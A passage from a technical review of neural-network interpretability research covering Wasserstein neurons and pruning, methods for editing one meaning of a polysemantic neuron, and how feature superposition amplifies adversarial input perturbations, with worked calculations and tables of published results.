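Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, identified another small group of unusually important neurons. In their work a neuron is one output of a linear layer in an MLP block, before any activation function. Across many inputs, the outputs of most such neurons follow a bell curve. A few have several peaks or other irregular shapes. To find them, Sawmya and colleagues rescale each neuron's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measure the distance to a standard normal distribution:

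W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

A neuron's Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference, over all z from 0 to 1, between F⁻¹(z) and Φ⁻¹(z). F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's rescaled outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the standard normal distribution. Neurons with a high distance are called Wasserstein neurons. In Llama-2-7B, one ordinary neuron scored 0.050 and one Wasserstein neuron scored 0.524. A neuron whose rescaled output is −1 half the time and +1 the other half would score about 0.54.

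These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues measure this with "mapping difficulty". They scale the distances between outputs by their median and the distances between inputs by their maximum. Then they divide the output distance by the input distance for each pair of inputs and average over pairs. If two inputs are a tenth of the maximum distance apart and their outputs differ by twice the median, the pair contributes 20. Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance were highly correlated.

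A neuron like this can depend heavily on a few weights. Consider a made-up neuron with weights (0.5, 0.5, 2, −2) and two inputs, (5, 5, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 0, 1). The inputs point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.98), but the outputs are 7 and 3. The first two weights contribute 5 to both outputs, so the difference comes entirely from the last two. Removing those two weights makes both outputs 5, so the neuron no longer separates the inputs.

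Sawmya and colleagues used SparseGPT, an algorithm that removes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, to prune weights in only 3% of the neurons in each linear layer of Llama-3-8B's MLP blocks. Pruning the 3% with the highest Wasserstein distance hurt the model far more than pruning a random 3%. It also did more harm than pruning the neurons with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights. When they removed 95% or more of the weights in the chosen neurons, performance collapsed for the Wasserstein neurons but not for random ones. These controls make it unlikely that Wasserstein neurons matter only because their outputs or weights are large. The Rosetta experiment does not rule out that explanation.

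### Entanglement and the number of features

Sawmya and colleagues call Wasserstein neurons highly entangled and regard them as a manifestation of polysemanticity. They argue that as a network represents more features, the feature directions become more alike, and some neurons must do more to separate them. But they assumed that every neuron is polysemantic to some degree and did not count features.

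A neuron that encodes many features responds the same way to unrelated inputs, such as cats and cars. Wasserstein neurons do nearly the reverse, responding differently to related inputs. Later work by some of the same researchers describes this behavior as complementary to superposition.

A neuron could easily have one property without the other. In fact, adding features may lower the Wasserstein distance, because the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Suppose a neuron adds up k independent features of equal strength, each equally likely to contribute −1 or +1. Applying the formula above gives these distances:

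| Features on the neuron | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

The monosemantic neuron has the highest score, and the neuron with 100 features has an ordinary one. Real features are rarer and less equal than those in this example, so it would take more of them to average out the irregularities. Even so, the example shows that Wasserstein distance can't substitute for a feature count. Until someone counts the features on Wasserstein neurons, their fragility is evidence about neurons that make fine distinctions, not about neurons with many or few features.

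### Wasserstein neurons and grammar

Many of those distinctions concern grammar. Modern language models often use activation functions that resemble the ReLU but let small negative values through, and the irregular part of a Wasserstein neuron's distribution often lies below zero. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) therefore zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function. They did this to the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer of three models with seven to eight billion parameters.

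This small change raised perplexity a lot. Producing the same rise with the least entangled neurons required changing about 20% of them in Qwen3 8B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B. Changing a random 1% of neurons had much less effect.

Kong and colleagues then compared interventions that had raised perplexity by similar amounts. To test grammar, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Changing the Wasserstein neurons greatly reduced accuracy on these tests, while changing the much larger group of less entangled neurons left it mostly intact. On eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, changing the larger group generally did more damage. In Llama, it raised errors by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for changing the Wasserstein neurons. One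 truthfulness test was an exception.

The extra errors in Llama were mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. These are among the most common tokens in English, which may help explain why so few neurons have such a large effect on average performance. The ranking of neurons also depends on the task. Removing the Wasserstein neurons harmed grammatical accuracy more than removing the other group did, but harmed general knowledge and reasoning less.

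### Pruning without losing distinctions

Sawmya and colleagues found that protecting Wasserstein neurons by leaving them unpruned and pruning the others harder doesn't solve the problem. They instead divided inputs into clusters and used a separate pruned copy of each layer for each cluster. This improved on SparseGPT by 77% for the neuron with a Wasserstein distance of 0.524 and by 18% for the ordinary neuron. The method is useful for analysis but impractical for compression because it stores many copies of the weights.

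Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, tried to choose better weights to remove. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the overall size of the input it acts on. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.5, 2, −2), the first two weights score about 3.5 and the last two score 2, so Wanda would remove the pair that separates the inputs. The new method, Wisp, replaces the size of the input with the size of the differences between inputs:

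score = |weight| × size of the input differences

The first two inputs don't vary, so their weights score 0 and Wisp removes them first. The outputs become 2 and −2, which preserves the difference of 4 but loses the shared value of 5.

Kong and colleagues also developed two variants. Wisp+ scores each neuron separately, using the 0.5% of sampled input pairs that the neuron pushes furthest apart relative to their original distance. Whisper modifies SparseGPT so that it mainly preserves differences between outputs, with a small term to help preserve their absolute values. In Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Whisper gave lower perplexity than SparseGPT at every pruning level tested, from 50% to 75% of weights. The gains grew as more weights were pruned. Whisper also did better in other model families and in Llama 3.1 405B.

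Only part of this success supports the idea that Wasserstein neurons need special protection. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen inputs is twice their variance, so Wisp in effect measures how much an input varies instead of its overall size. Kong and colleagues confirmed that a version based directly on this variation performs almost identically. Measuring variation could improve pruning for any neuron whose inputs have a large constant part. Wisp+ is more closely tied to Wasserstein neurons. It gave their weights higher scores, better preserved their mapping difficulty, and generally outperformed Wisp.

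### Feature importance and feature count

The neurons that did the most damage in the Rosetta result were probably the more monosemantic ones. If some features matter much more than others, this is compatible with the claim that neurons with more features are more sensitive. As a rough illustration, suppose the harm from changing a neuron by one unit is the sum, over its features, of importance multiplied by squared loading. A neuron with one feature of importance 1 and loading 0.9 has a sensitivity of 0.81. A neuron with ten features, each of importance 0.05 and loading 0.3, has a sensitivity of 0.045. Giving the second neuron another such feature makes it 10% more sensitive, but still far less sensitive than the first.

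Dravid and colleagues assume in their theory that networks represent their most important features in their least polysemantic neurons. If so, the neurons that do the most damage when removed could have few features, even if adding features to any given neuron would make it more sensitive. A high feature count would then be a poor way to find a network's weak points.

The experiments also differed in what they changed and what they measured. Gong and colleagues changed coordinates of the vectors that pass between blocks and measured movement towards the meanings of a neuron's features. The language-model studies here changed neurons inside the MLP blocks and measured perplexity, KL divergence or accuracy. A direct comparison would require counting the features on each MLP neuron in a model such as Pythia-160M before ablating that neuron. In one result from Gong and colleagues, masking the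 neurons with the most features had less effect than masking those with fewer, which fits the Rosetta pattern.

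## Changing one meaning of a shared neuron

Masking a neuron affects every feature it carries, so removing one concept this way can damage others. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, zeroing 23 neurons linked to Van Gogh removed the painter's style but also altered images of unrelated concepts. After 14 neurons linked to dogs were zeroed, the model could still draw dogs because other neurons also held the concept.

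Some of the damage that researchers attribute to polysemantic neurons may therefore come from masking whole neurons. Choosing the neurons more carefully can help, as Ait Hou and Hwa found with the senses of a word. Other methods change only part of what a neuron does, by acting on certain activation levels or by removing part of its weights.

### Activation ranges

A neuron might express different concepts at different activation levels. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that classify text, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They treated each class, such as sports news or business news, as a concept. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, mostly in the penultimate layer, rather than the hidden units of MLP blocks.

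For each class, they ranked neurons by average absolute activation and called the top 30% salient. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was salient for two classes. In GPT-2, the salient neurons for positive and negative film reviews from the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets of neurons. This is a loose test of polysemanticity, because a neuron with large activations on all text would be salient for both classes. A neuron that tracks only sentiment would also pass if it had large positive values for good reviews and large negative values for bad ones.

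Within one class, most neurons' activations roughly followed a bell curve. Haider and colleagues therefore gave each concept a range around its average activation μ:

range = μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where σ is the standard deviation. They zeroed a salient neuron only when its activation fell inside the target concept's range. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on sports and 1 on business, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for both. The sports range runs from 2.5 to 5.5 and the business range from −0.5 to 2.5, so zeroing the sports range leaves almost all business activations alone.

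The method depends on this separation. If both concepts have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one can calculate how often the target's range also catches the other concept:

| Distance between averages | Other concept's activations zeroed |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 99% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

### Range-limited and whole-neuron masking

Haider and colleagues masked 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, choosing those most salient for the target class. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the target class and on the other classes.

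| Model and task | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

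The range limit prevented 57% to 90% of the damage to other classes in GPT-2, but only 15% to 27% in Llama. In BERT, an older language model, neither method lowered accuracy on the other classes.

The losses on the target class are similar because a range of 2.5 standard deviations covers nearly 99% of a normal distribution, so the two methods zero almost the same neurons on target texts. On other texts, the range limit zeroes fewer neurons, which could reduce the damage regardless of what those neurons encode. A useful control would zero as many salient neurons on each text as the range limit does, but choose them at random. Haider and colleagues do not report one.

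The same explanation could apply to general performance. Masking whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, while range-limited masking raised it to about 8.

Tests on single words are closer to ordinary language modelling. When Haider and colleagues targeted the word "they" in Llama, whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy by 50 points on "they" and 40 points on other pronouns. Range-limited masking lowered it by 61 points on "they" and 9 points on other pronouns. When they targeted exclamation marks, whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy more on other punctuation (59 points) than on exclamation marks (38 points). Range-limited masking lowered accuracy on other punctuation by 18 points.

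### Turning neurons down

Another way to make a change less coarse is to make it weaker. Haider and colleagues also tried dampening, which multiplies an activation by a fraction instead of setting it to zero. (The paper gives this fraction as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another.) In an adaptive version, the fraction rises from 0 at the concept's average activation to 0.5 at the edges of its range. These are the average losses across the 14 encyclopedia classes in Llama, calculated from the paper's results for each class:

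| Change | Loss on target class | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the whole neuron | 98 | 90 |
| Zero within the range | 98 | 66 |
| Dampen the whole neuron | 71 | 32 |
| Dampen within the range | 70 | 23 |
| Adaptive dampening within the range | 69 | 19 |

Dampening whole neurons did less than half as much damage to other classes as zeroing activations within the range, though it also removed less of the target. The damage therefore depends on how strong the change is as well as how selective it is. An experiment that only masks neurons could greatly overstate how much a moderate change would harm other concepts.

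### Overlapping ranges

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their measurements vary widely. In BERT, 86% of comparisons between encyclopedia classes showed less than 25% overlap. In Llama, 4% of comparisons between emotions did, and 42% showed more than 75% overlap. One GPT-2 neuron that was salient for all four news topics had partly separate distributions for them, while another's overlapped completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also found that the groups of tokens to which a neuron responds overlap across activation levels.

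Range-limited masking can damage non-target emotions more than masking whole neurons does. In layer 10 of GPT-2, it lowered accuracy on them by an average of 23 points, compared with 14 for whole-neuron masking, although it also removed more of the target emotion. In layers 9 and 11, the two methods did about equal damage to other emotions. Range-limited masking gave better results in the final layer, so choosing that layer favours the method.

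Masking can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. When Haider and colleagues targeted science and technology news in GPT-2, the model's average confidence in the correct answer for the other topics fell by 51 points with the range limit and by 4 without it. One possible reason is that range-limited masking sets an activation just inside the range to zero but leaves one just outside unchanged, which may produce combinations of activations that later layers rarely receive.

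### Vocabulary channels

An alternative to using activation ranges is to use the word-related components that Avrahamy and colleagues found in neurons' weights, which they call "vocabulary channels". Their method, ROTATE, needs only the model's weights and no text. They applied it to 100 random MLP neurons from each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A weight vector w has one entry per coordinate of the residual stream. Multiplying w by U, the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to average, their kurtosis is high. Avrahamy and colleagues take high kurtosis as a sign that the vector represents one concept. In Llama-2-7B, neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts typically had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons.

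The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Reflect w in a random direction to get a new vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection to minimise −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w), where K is the kurtosis of v's token scores, measured so that a normal distribution has a value of 0. The first term rewards a sharp focus on a few tokens, the second keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance.
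3. Save v as a channel and hide the tokens with the most extreme scores.
4. Repeat, up to 50 times, so that each round has to find a different set of tokens.

The algorithm has to hide tokens, because without this step it kept finding much the same direction over 20 rounds. Those rounds accounted for 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% when the algorithm hid tokens. Runs from different random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The number of channels doesn't show how many features a neuron has, because the researchers fixed it at 50 for every neuron.

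The channels separate two roles of one neuron in Gemma. Its activation is positive on code and technical text about negative numbers, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its activation is negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "until" and "wait". An activation range could also separate these roles, because they fall on opposite sides of zero.

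### Removing one channel

To remove a channel v, scaled to length 1, Avrahamy and colleagues subtract its share of the weight vector:

new w = w − (w · v)v

The researchers first removed channels from the weights that control when a neuron activates. They took each neuron's 1,000 most activating examples and assigned each one to the channel it aligned with most. Removing a channel brought activations on its own examples close to zero and left activations on other channels' examples almost unchanged. Assigning each example to its best-aligned channel guarantees some of this selectivity.

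The second test concerned the weights that determine which words a neuron promotes. Because these channels all act together, text that activates the neuron can't separate them. Avrahamy and colleagues instead gave the model a prompt with examples of repeated words, then replaced the internal representation of the final placeholder with the neuron's output weights. The words the model generated indicated what those weights encoded.

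Removing a channel reduced the frequency of its own 50 top tokens by 87% to 90% on average, while removing a different channel of the same neuron raised their frequency by 14% to 24%. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that a channel's tokens become more prominent when competing channels disappear. In the paper's example, removing a channel cut its tokens from about 18% of the generated words to 2%. If all other words kept their relative proportions, their combined share would rise from 82% to 98%, so each would become about 20% more frequent, which is within the observed range.

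The effects of removing a different channel varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. If those effects were normally distributed, between a third and two-fifths of removals would have made the monitored tokens less frequent. Some channels may therefore still interfere with each other.

This test also doesn't measure the model's normal behavior. The researchers multiplied the output weights by up to 400 and inserted them at the start of the network, where the neuron never writes. The results show that the model can read separate groups of words from the weights, but they don't show how much removing a channel would change its predictions on ordinary text.

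The channels also leave much of a neuron unexplained. A language model could pick the matching channel's description from five options for 49% to 60% of strongly activating texts. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so if the model guessed whenever it didn't recognise the match, it recognised the match for 36% to 50% of texts. Descriptions based on SAE features did worse, at 36% to 49% before any correction for guessing. ROTATE also looks only for features that align with the vocabulary, so it can miss neurons that track position or regulate confidence.

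### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

In image models, researchers can divide a neuron into parts that add up exactly to the original. *DUNE* finds groups of image regions that strongly activate the neuron through different incoming connections, then creates a subunit for each group. If a connection clearly matters more to one group, that group's subunit gets the connection's whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

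Splitting a neuron into subunits leaves the intact network's output unchanged, but removing one subunit can still weaken the response to other concepts. For example, a made-up neuron has a weight of 1 for dogs, 1 for violins and 0.6 for a texture that both share. The dog and violin subunits each get half of the texture weight, or 0.3. If the violin and texture inputs are both 1 and the dog input is 0, the neuron's response is 1.6, and removing the dog subunit lowers it to 1.3.

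*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead gives both concepts the full weight of each shared connection and adds a third unit that subtracts the duplicate. In the example, removing the dog unit and the third unit together would leave the response to a violin at 1.6. This method needs class labels to identify the two concepts.

### Coarse changes and sensitivity

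Gong and colleagues scaled whole activations, which changes all of a neuron's features at once. A neuron with 50 features could therefore look more sensitive in their test than a monosemantic one, even if changing any single feature would matter equally in both. The range experiments suggest that part of the damage from masking a whole neuron comes from disrupting all its features together, and the channel experiments suggest that at least some meanings can be removed separately.

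Someone who wants a model to forget one concept can choose an edit narrower than changing a whole neuron. But random noise or a faulty calculation alters the neuron's whole activation, so it can affect every feature the neuron represents.

Neither Haider and colleagues nor Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons with different feature counts. Haider and colleagues masked hundreds of neurons at once, so they didn't measure how sensitive any single neuron is. A more direct test would remove one channel at a time from neurons with few features and neurons with many, then compare the resulting KL divergence on ordinary text with that from masking the whole neuron. If neurons with more features were more sensitive only under whole-neuron masking, the likely reason would be that masking removes all of a neuron's channels at once.

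## How feature interference amplifies small changes to the input

An attacker usually can't change a network's neurons directly, but can change its input. In a layer with superposition, an input change that slightly alters many features can add up to a large change in the readout of one feature. This is why layers packed with features are claimed to be more vulnerable. Experiments on toy networks support the claim, but the evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Neither kind of experiment shows that the vulnerability lies in polysemantic neurons, because rotating a layer changes how many features each neuron represents without changing which attacks succeed.

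### How small changes add up

Suppose a layer represents n features in m dimensions, and each feature's direction wᵢ has length 1. If an attacker changes the strength of each feature i by δᵢ, the readout of feature j changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

Only changes to feature j affect its readout when the feature directions are perpendicular, but changes to other features also affect it when the directions overlap. An attacker can then raise some features and lower others so that all the contributions push the readout the same way.

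Attacks have a limited budget. Under an L2 budget of e, the squares of all the changes can add up to no more than e². The attacker gets the most from this budget by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with feature j, which moves the readout by

e √(Σᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

The pentagon example and the general formula below are derived here from these definitions and are not published results. Both assume that the attacker can push every feature in either direction.

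In the pentagon, five features have directions 72 degrees apart in a plane. This is the best attack on the readout of feature 1:

| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Change to the feature | Effect on readout 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63e | 0.63e |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20e | 0.06e |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.51e | 0.41e |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.51e | 0.41e |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.20e | 0.06e |

The squared overlaps add up to 5/2, so the readout moves by e√(5/2), or about 1.58e. If the features were perpendicular, the same budget would move it by only e. Feature 1's own change accounts for 40% of the shift. An attacker who leaves feature 1 alone can still move its readout by 1.22e, which would be impossible with perpendicular features.

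The five readouts together can move even further. The layer turns the attacker's changes into a change in the activation vector, which can be up to √(5/2) times the budget e. Reading the features back stretches that change by √(5/2) again, so the whole output can move by up to 5e/2. With perpendicular features, it can move by at most e.

### The general formula

The pentagon spreads its features evenly, meaning that no direction in the plane gets a larger share of them than any other. More precisely, the squared components of the feature directions along any line through the origin add up to n/m. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the largest possible changes are therefore

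one readout: e √(n/m)
whole output: e (n/m)

The ratio n/m is the number of features per dimension. These are the values for several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | One readout | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular features | 1 | e | e |
| Three features, 120 degrees apart | 1.5 | 1.22e | 1.5e |
| Two pairs of opposite features in a plane | 2 | 1.41e | 2e |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 1.58e | 2.5e |
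| 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions | 5 | 2.24e | 5e |

Arranging features unevenly can protect some of them, but only by exposing others more, and it does no better on average. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on the overlap between directions of length 1: the squared overlaps between different features must add up to at least n(n − m)/m. The squared shift caused by the best attack on each readout therefore averages at least e²(n/m).

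Shrinking the readouts doesn't help either. If the network multiplied all the pentagon's readouts by 0.4, the best attack would move one of them by only 0.63e. But the readout for a feature with strength 1 would also shrink, to 0.4, so the shift would be just as large relative to the signal as before.

Superposition also amplifies the effect of random changes. A change of total size e in a random direction moves one readout by about e/√5, or 0.45e, when the five features are perpendicular and by about 0.71e when they form a pentagon, an increase by the same factor of 1.58. With or without superposition, the best attack has √n times the effect of a typical random change, so attacks are much worse than noise when there are many features.

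The size of the shift also depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. Attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel instead of the total change. If an attacker could change every feature by up to e, the readout could move by up to e times the sum of the absolute overlaps, or 3.24e for the pentagon. With 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features is only about 0.035, but the total shift could exceed 1,000e. This is an extreme case, because an attacker who changes pixels can't set thousands of features independently.

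*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a related account of why compressed networks can be fragile. It shows that when a few neurons or directions dominate a layer's weights, a bound on the layer's operator norm rises. The operator norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a change in its input, and it is √(n/m) in the calculation above.

### What a ReLU changes

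A ReLU on the output can't make any of these shifts larger, and it removes any shift in a readout that stays below zero. Suppose feature 1 of the pentagon is active at strength 1 and the others are absent. The five readouts are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A small change to the input can affect only the three positive outputs, so the largest possible change in the whole output falls from 2.5e to 2.13e.

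Networks can also learn a negative bias, which they add to each readout before the ReLU. A bias of −0.4 turns the two false readings of 0.31 into −0.09, which the ReLU sets to zero. Small attacks can then affect only the output for feature 1, and the limit falls to 1.58e. However, the bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.6. Once the budget reaches about 0.06, an attacker can raise one of the blocked readouts above zero and create a false reading.

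Feature interference explains how a network can work well on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to small changes to the input. If features are rarely active together, the interference is usually small enough for the bias to suppress it. An attacker can choose a combination of features that natural inputs never contain, which can produce more interference than the bias suppresses.

### Vulnerability in toy networks

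Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022 and tested it in networks that compress features and then recover them through a ReLU. They limited attacks to 10% of the average size of the input. Searching for attacks by following the gradient worked poorly when features were very sparse, because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time and a small change had no effect on them. Elhage and colleagues instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used whichever did the most damage.

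Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The formula above predicts that vulnerability rises with this number, although the exact relationship depends on the ReLU and on how one measures the damage. More training data might not fix the problem. If features are sparse, superposition gives the lowest average error even with unlimited data, so training to minimize that error doesn't favor removing it. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing theories that don't involve it.

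Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, with each feature present in between 10% and 100% of inputs. Their main attack added a little noise to the input to avoid a zero gradient, then took one step in the direction that most increased the error. The perturbation was again limited to 10% of the average input size.

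Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with the original type of attack, the correlation was about 0.99. But the sparsity of the data affects both the network and the test inputs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. They argue that this should hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU outputs open to attack. Training networks to resist attacks varies superposition without changing the underlying data, and in their toy networks it lowered both superposition and vulnerability.

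The one exception to the upward trend came when the features formed opposite pairs, with two features to each dimension, and vulnerability dropped before rising again. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this drop, but the ReLU may be part of the reason. Raising one readout in an opposite pair lowers the other by the same amount, so at most one of the two can be positive. This reduces the largest change in the whole output from 2e to 1.41e, a much bigger reduction than in the pentagon. The reduction could explain why pairs are safer than more crowded arrangements, but not why vulnerability was higher just before the pairs formed.

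### Predicting the best attack

To fool a classifier, an attacker only needs to make a wrong class score highest, and doesn't have to distort a particular readout. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out the best way to do this in a simple network in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes.

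Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the true class and the attacker's target. A change δ to the input changes the target's lead over the true class by (w_t − w_s) · Eδ. Under an L2 budget, the best attack is therefore proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the direction that encodes the evidence for a class was close to the direction used to read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class i roughly in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s), so it can also change the evidence for classes other than the true class and the target.

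The pentagon gives a striking example. Suppose the five features are now classes, and an input contains evidence of strength 1 for class 1 and nothing else. The smallest change that brings class 2 level with class 1 has a total size of 0.37:

| Class | Change in evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 (true class) | −0.14 |
| 2 (target) | +0.14 |
| 3 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.22 |

The attack changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 the most. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, at 0.86, so a slightly larger attack makes the network choose the wrong class. If evidence can't fall below zero, the attacker has to leave the evidence for class 5 unchanged, and the required change rises to 0.47. With perpendicular classes, the required change would be 0.71, but it would leave classes 1 and 2 with equal evidence, so going any further would make class 2 the right answer.

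### Tests of the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error while keeping the change within a budget. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU to the output did not change the averages for the two larger networks. Attacks that don't use gradients matched the formula less well, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for two methods in the largest network.

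This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, the gradient of the target's lead points in the formula's direction whether or not the classes overlap, so a gradient-based attack should match that direction even without superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Experiments that varied the amount of compression are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. Stevinson and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack as they added classes to networks of fixed width:

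| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension increased. At each ratio above one, the wider network was more robust, so the ratio isn't the only thing that matters. Adding classes also gives the network more wrong answers to choose from, which could account for part of the decline. The test without compression has a similar limitation. Shi and colleagues point out that it changes the network's width relative to the number of classes, instead of removing the overlap from a network that has more classes than dimensions.

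Another test kept one class's direction perpendicular to those of all the other classes during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for the perpendicular class, as the formula predicts.

The arrangement of the classes matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane, where classes 1 and 2 point along the two axes. If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't involve class 3. If class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71), the attack changes it strongly. By the formula, the same budget moves the target's lead by 1.41e in the first arrangement, no more than with the two perpendicular classes alone, and by 2e in the second. Both layers have 1.5 classes per dimension, so that ratio can't fully determine how vulnerable a given class is.

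### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example that fools one network often fools another, even one trained separately. Superposition could explain this. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same combination of input changes will exploit the overlaps in both.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which classes tended to appear together in the training data. They trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting points, then measured how often an attack on one network worked on another:

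| Training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Classes appear independently | 5% |
| Classes appear in pairs | 33% |
| Each class tends to appear with its neighbours in a ring | 98% |

When classes appeared independently, each network placed them around the plane in an arbitrary order, so an attack that raised the target's score in one network could lower it in another. The ring pattern led nearly every network to the same order, so attacks almost always transferred. Real data also contains correlations, which could push separately trained networks towards similar arrangements.

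### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Vision transformers apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. They inserted a narrow layer just before the classification head, the final set of weights that scores each class. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

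For each successful attack, the effect of the pixel changes on every class's score was measured and compared with the pattern predicted from overlaps in the head. The comparison excluded the true class and the target, which would have inflated the correlation. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships.

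| Width of the layer | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell as the layer widened and the class directions overlapped less. It also fell from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so a loss of accuracy in the narrow networks can't explain the trend.

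Some of this correlation is expected in a layer with only two dimensions, because any movement towards the target has to lie within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. If the classes were evenly spaced and every such movement were equally likely, the correlation would average about 0.64 with the true class and the target included. The observed 0.89 is well above this rough baseline.

The more serious difficulty is that widening the layer barely made the networks more robust. Assuming the attacks never corrected an error, they fooled the narrowest network on about 80% of the images it had classified correctly and the widest on about 85%. If overlap in the head were the main source of vulnerability, the widest network should have been much harder to fool. However, accuracy under attack was so low at every width that a smaller attack budget might have revealed a difference.

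Stevinson and colleagues use the same results to argue that the narrow networks weren't vulnerable merely because they had less capacity. Accuracy on images with blur, noise or simulated weather rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. This suggests that attacks exploit something other than a general lack of capacity, but it doesn't show that overlap in the head is the cause.

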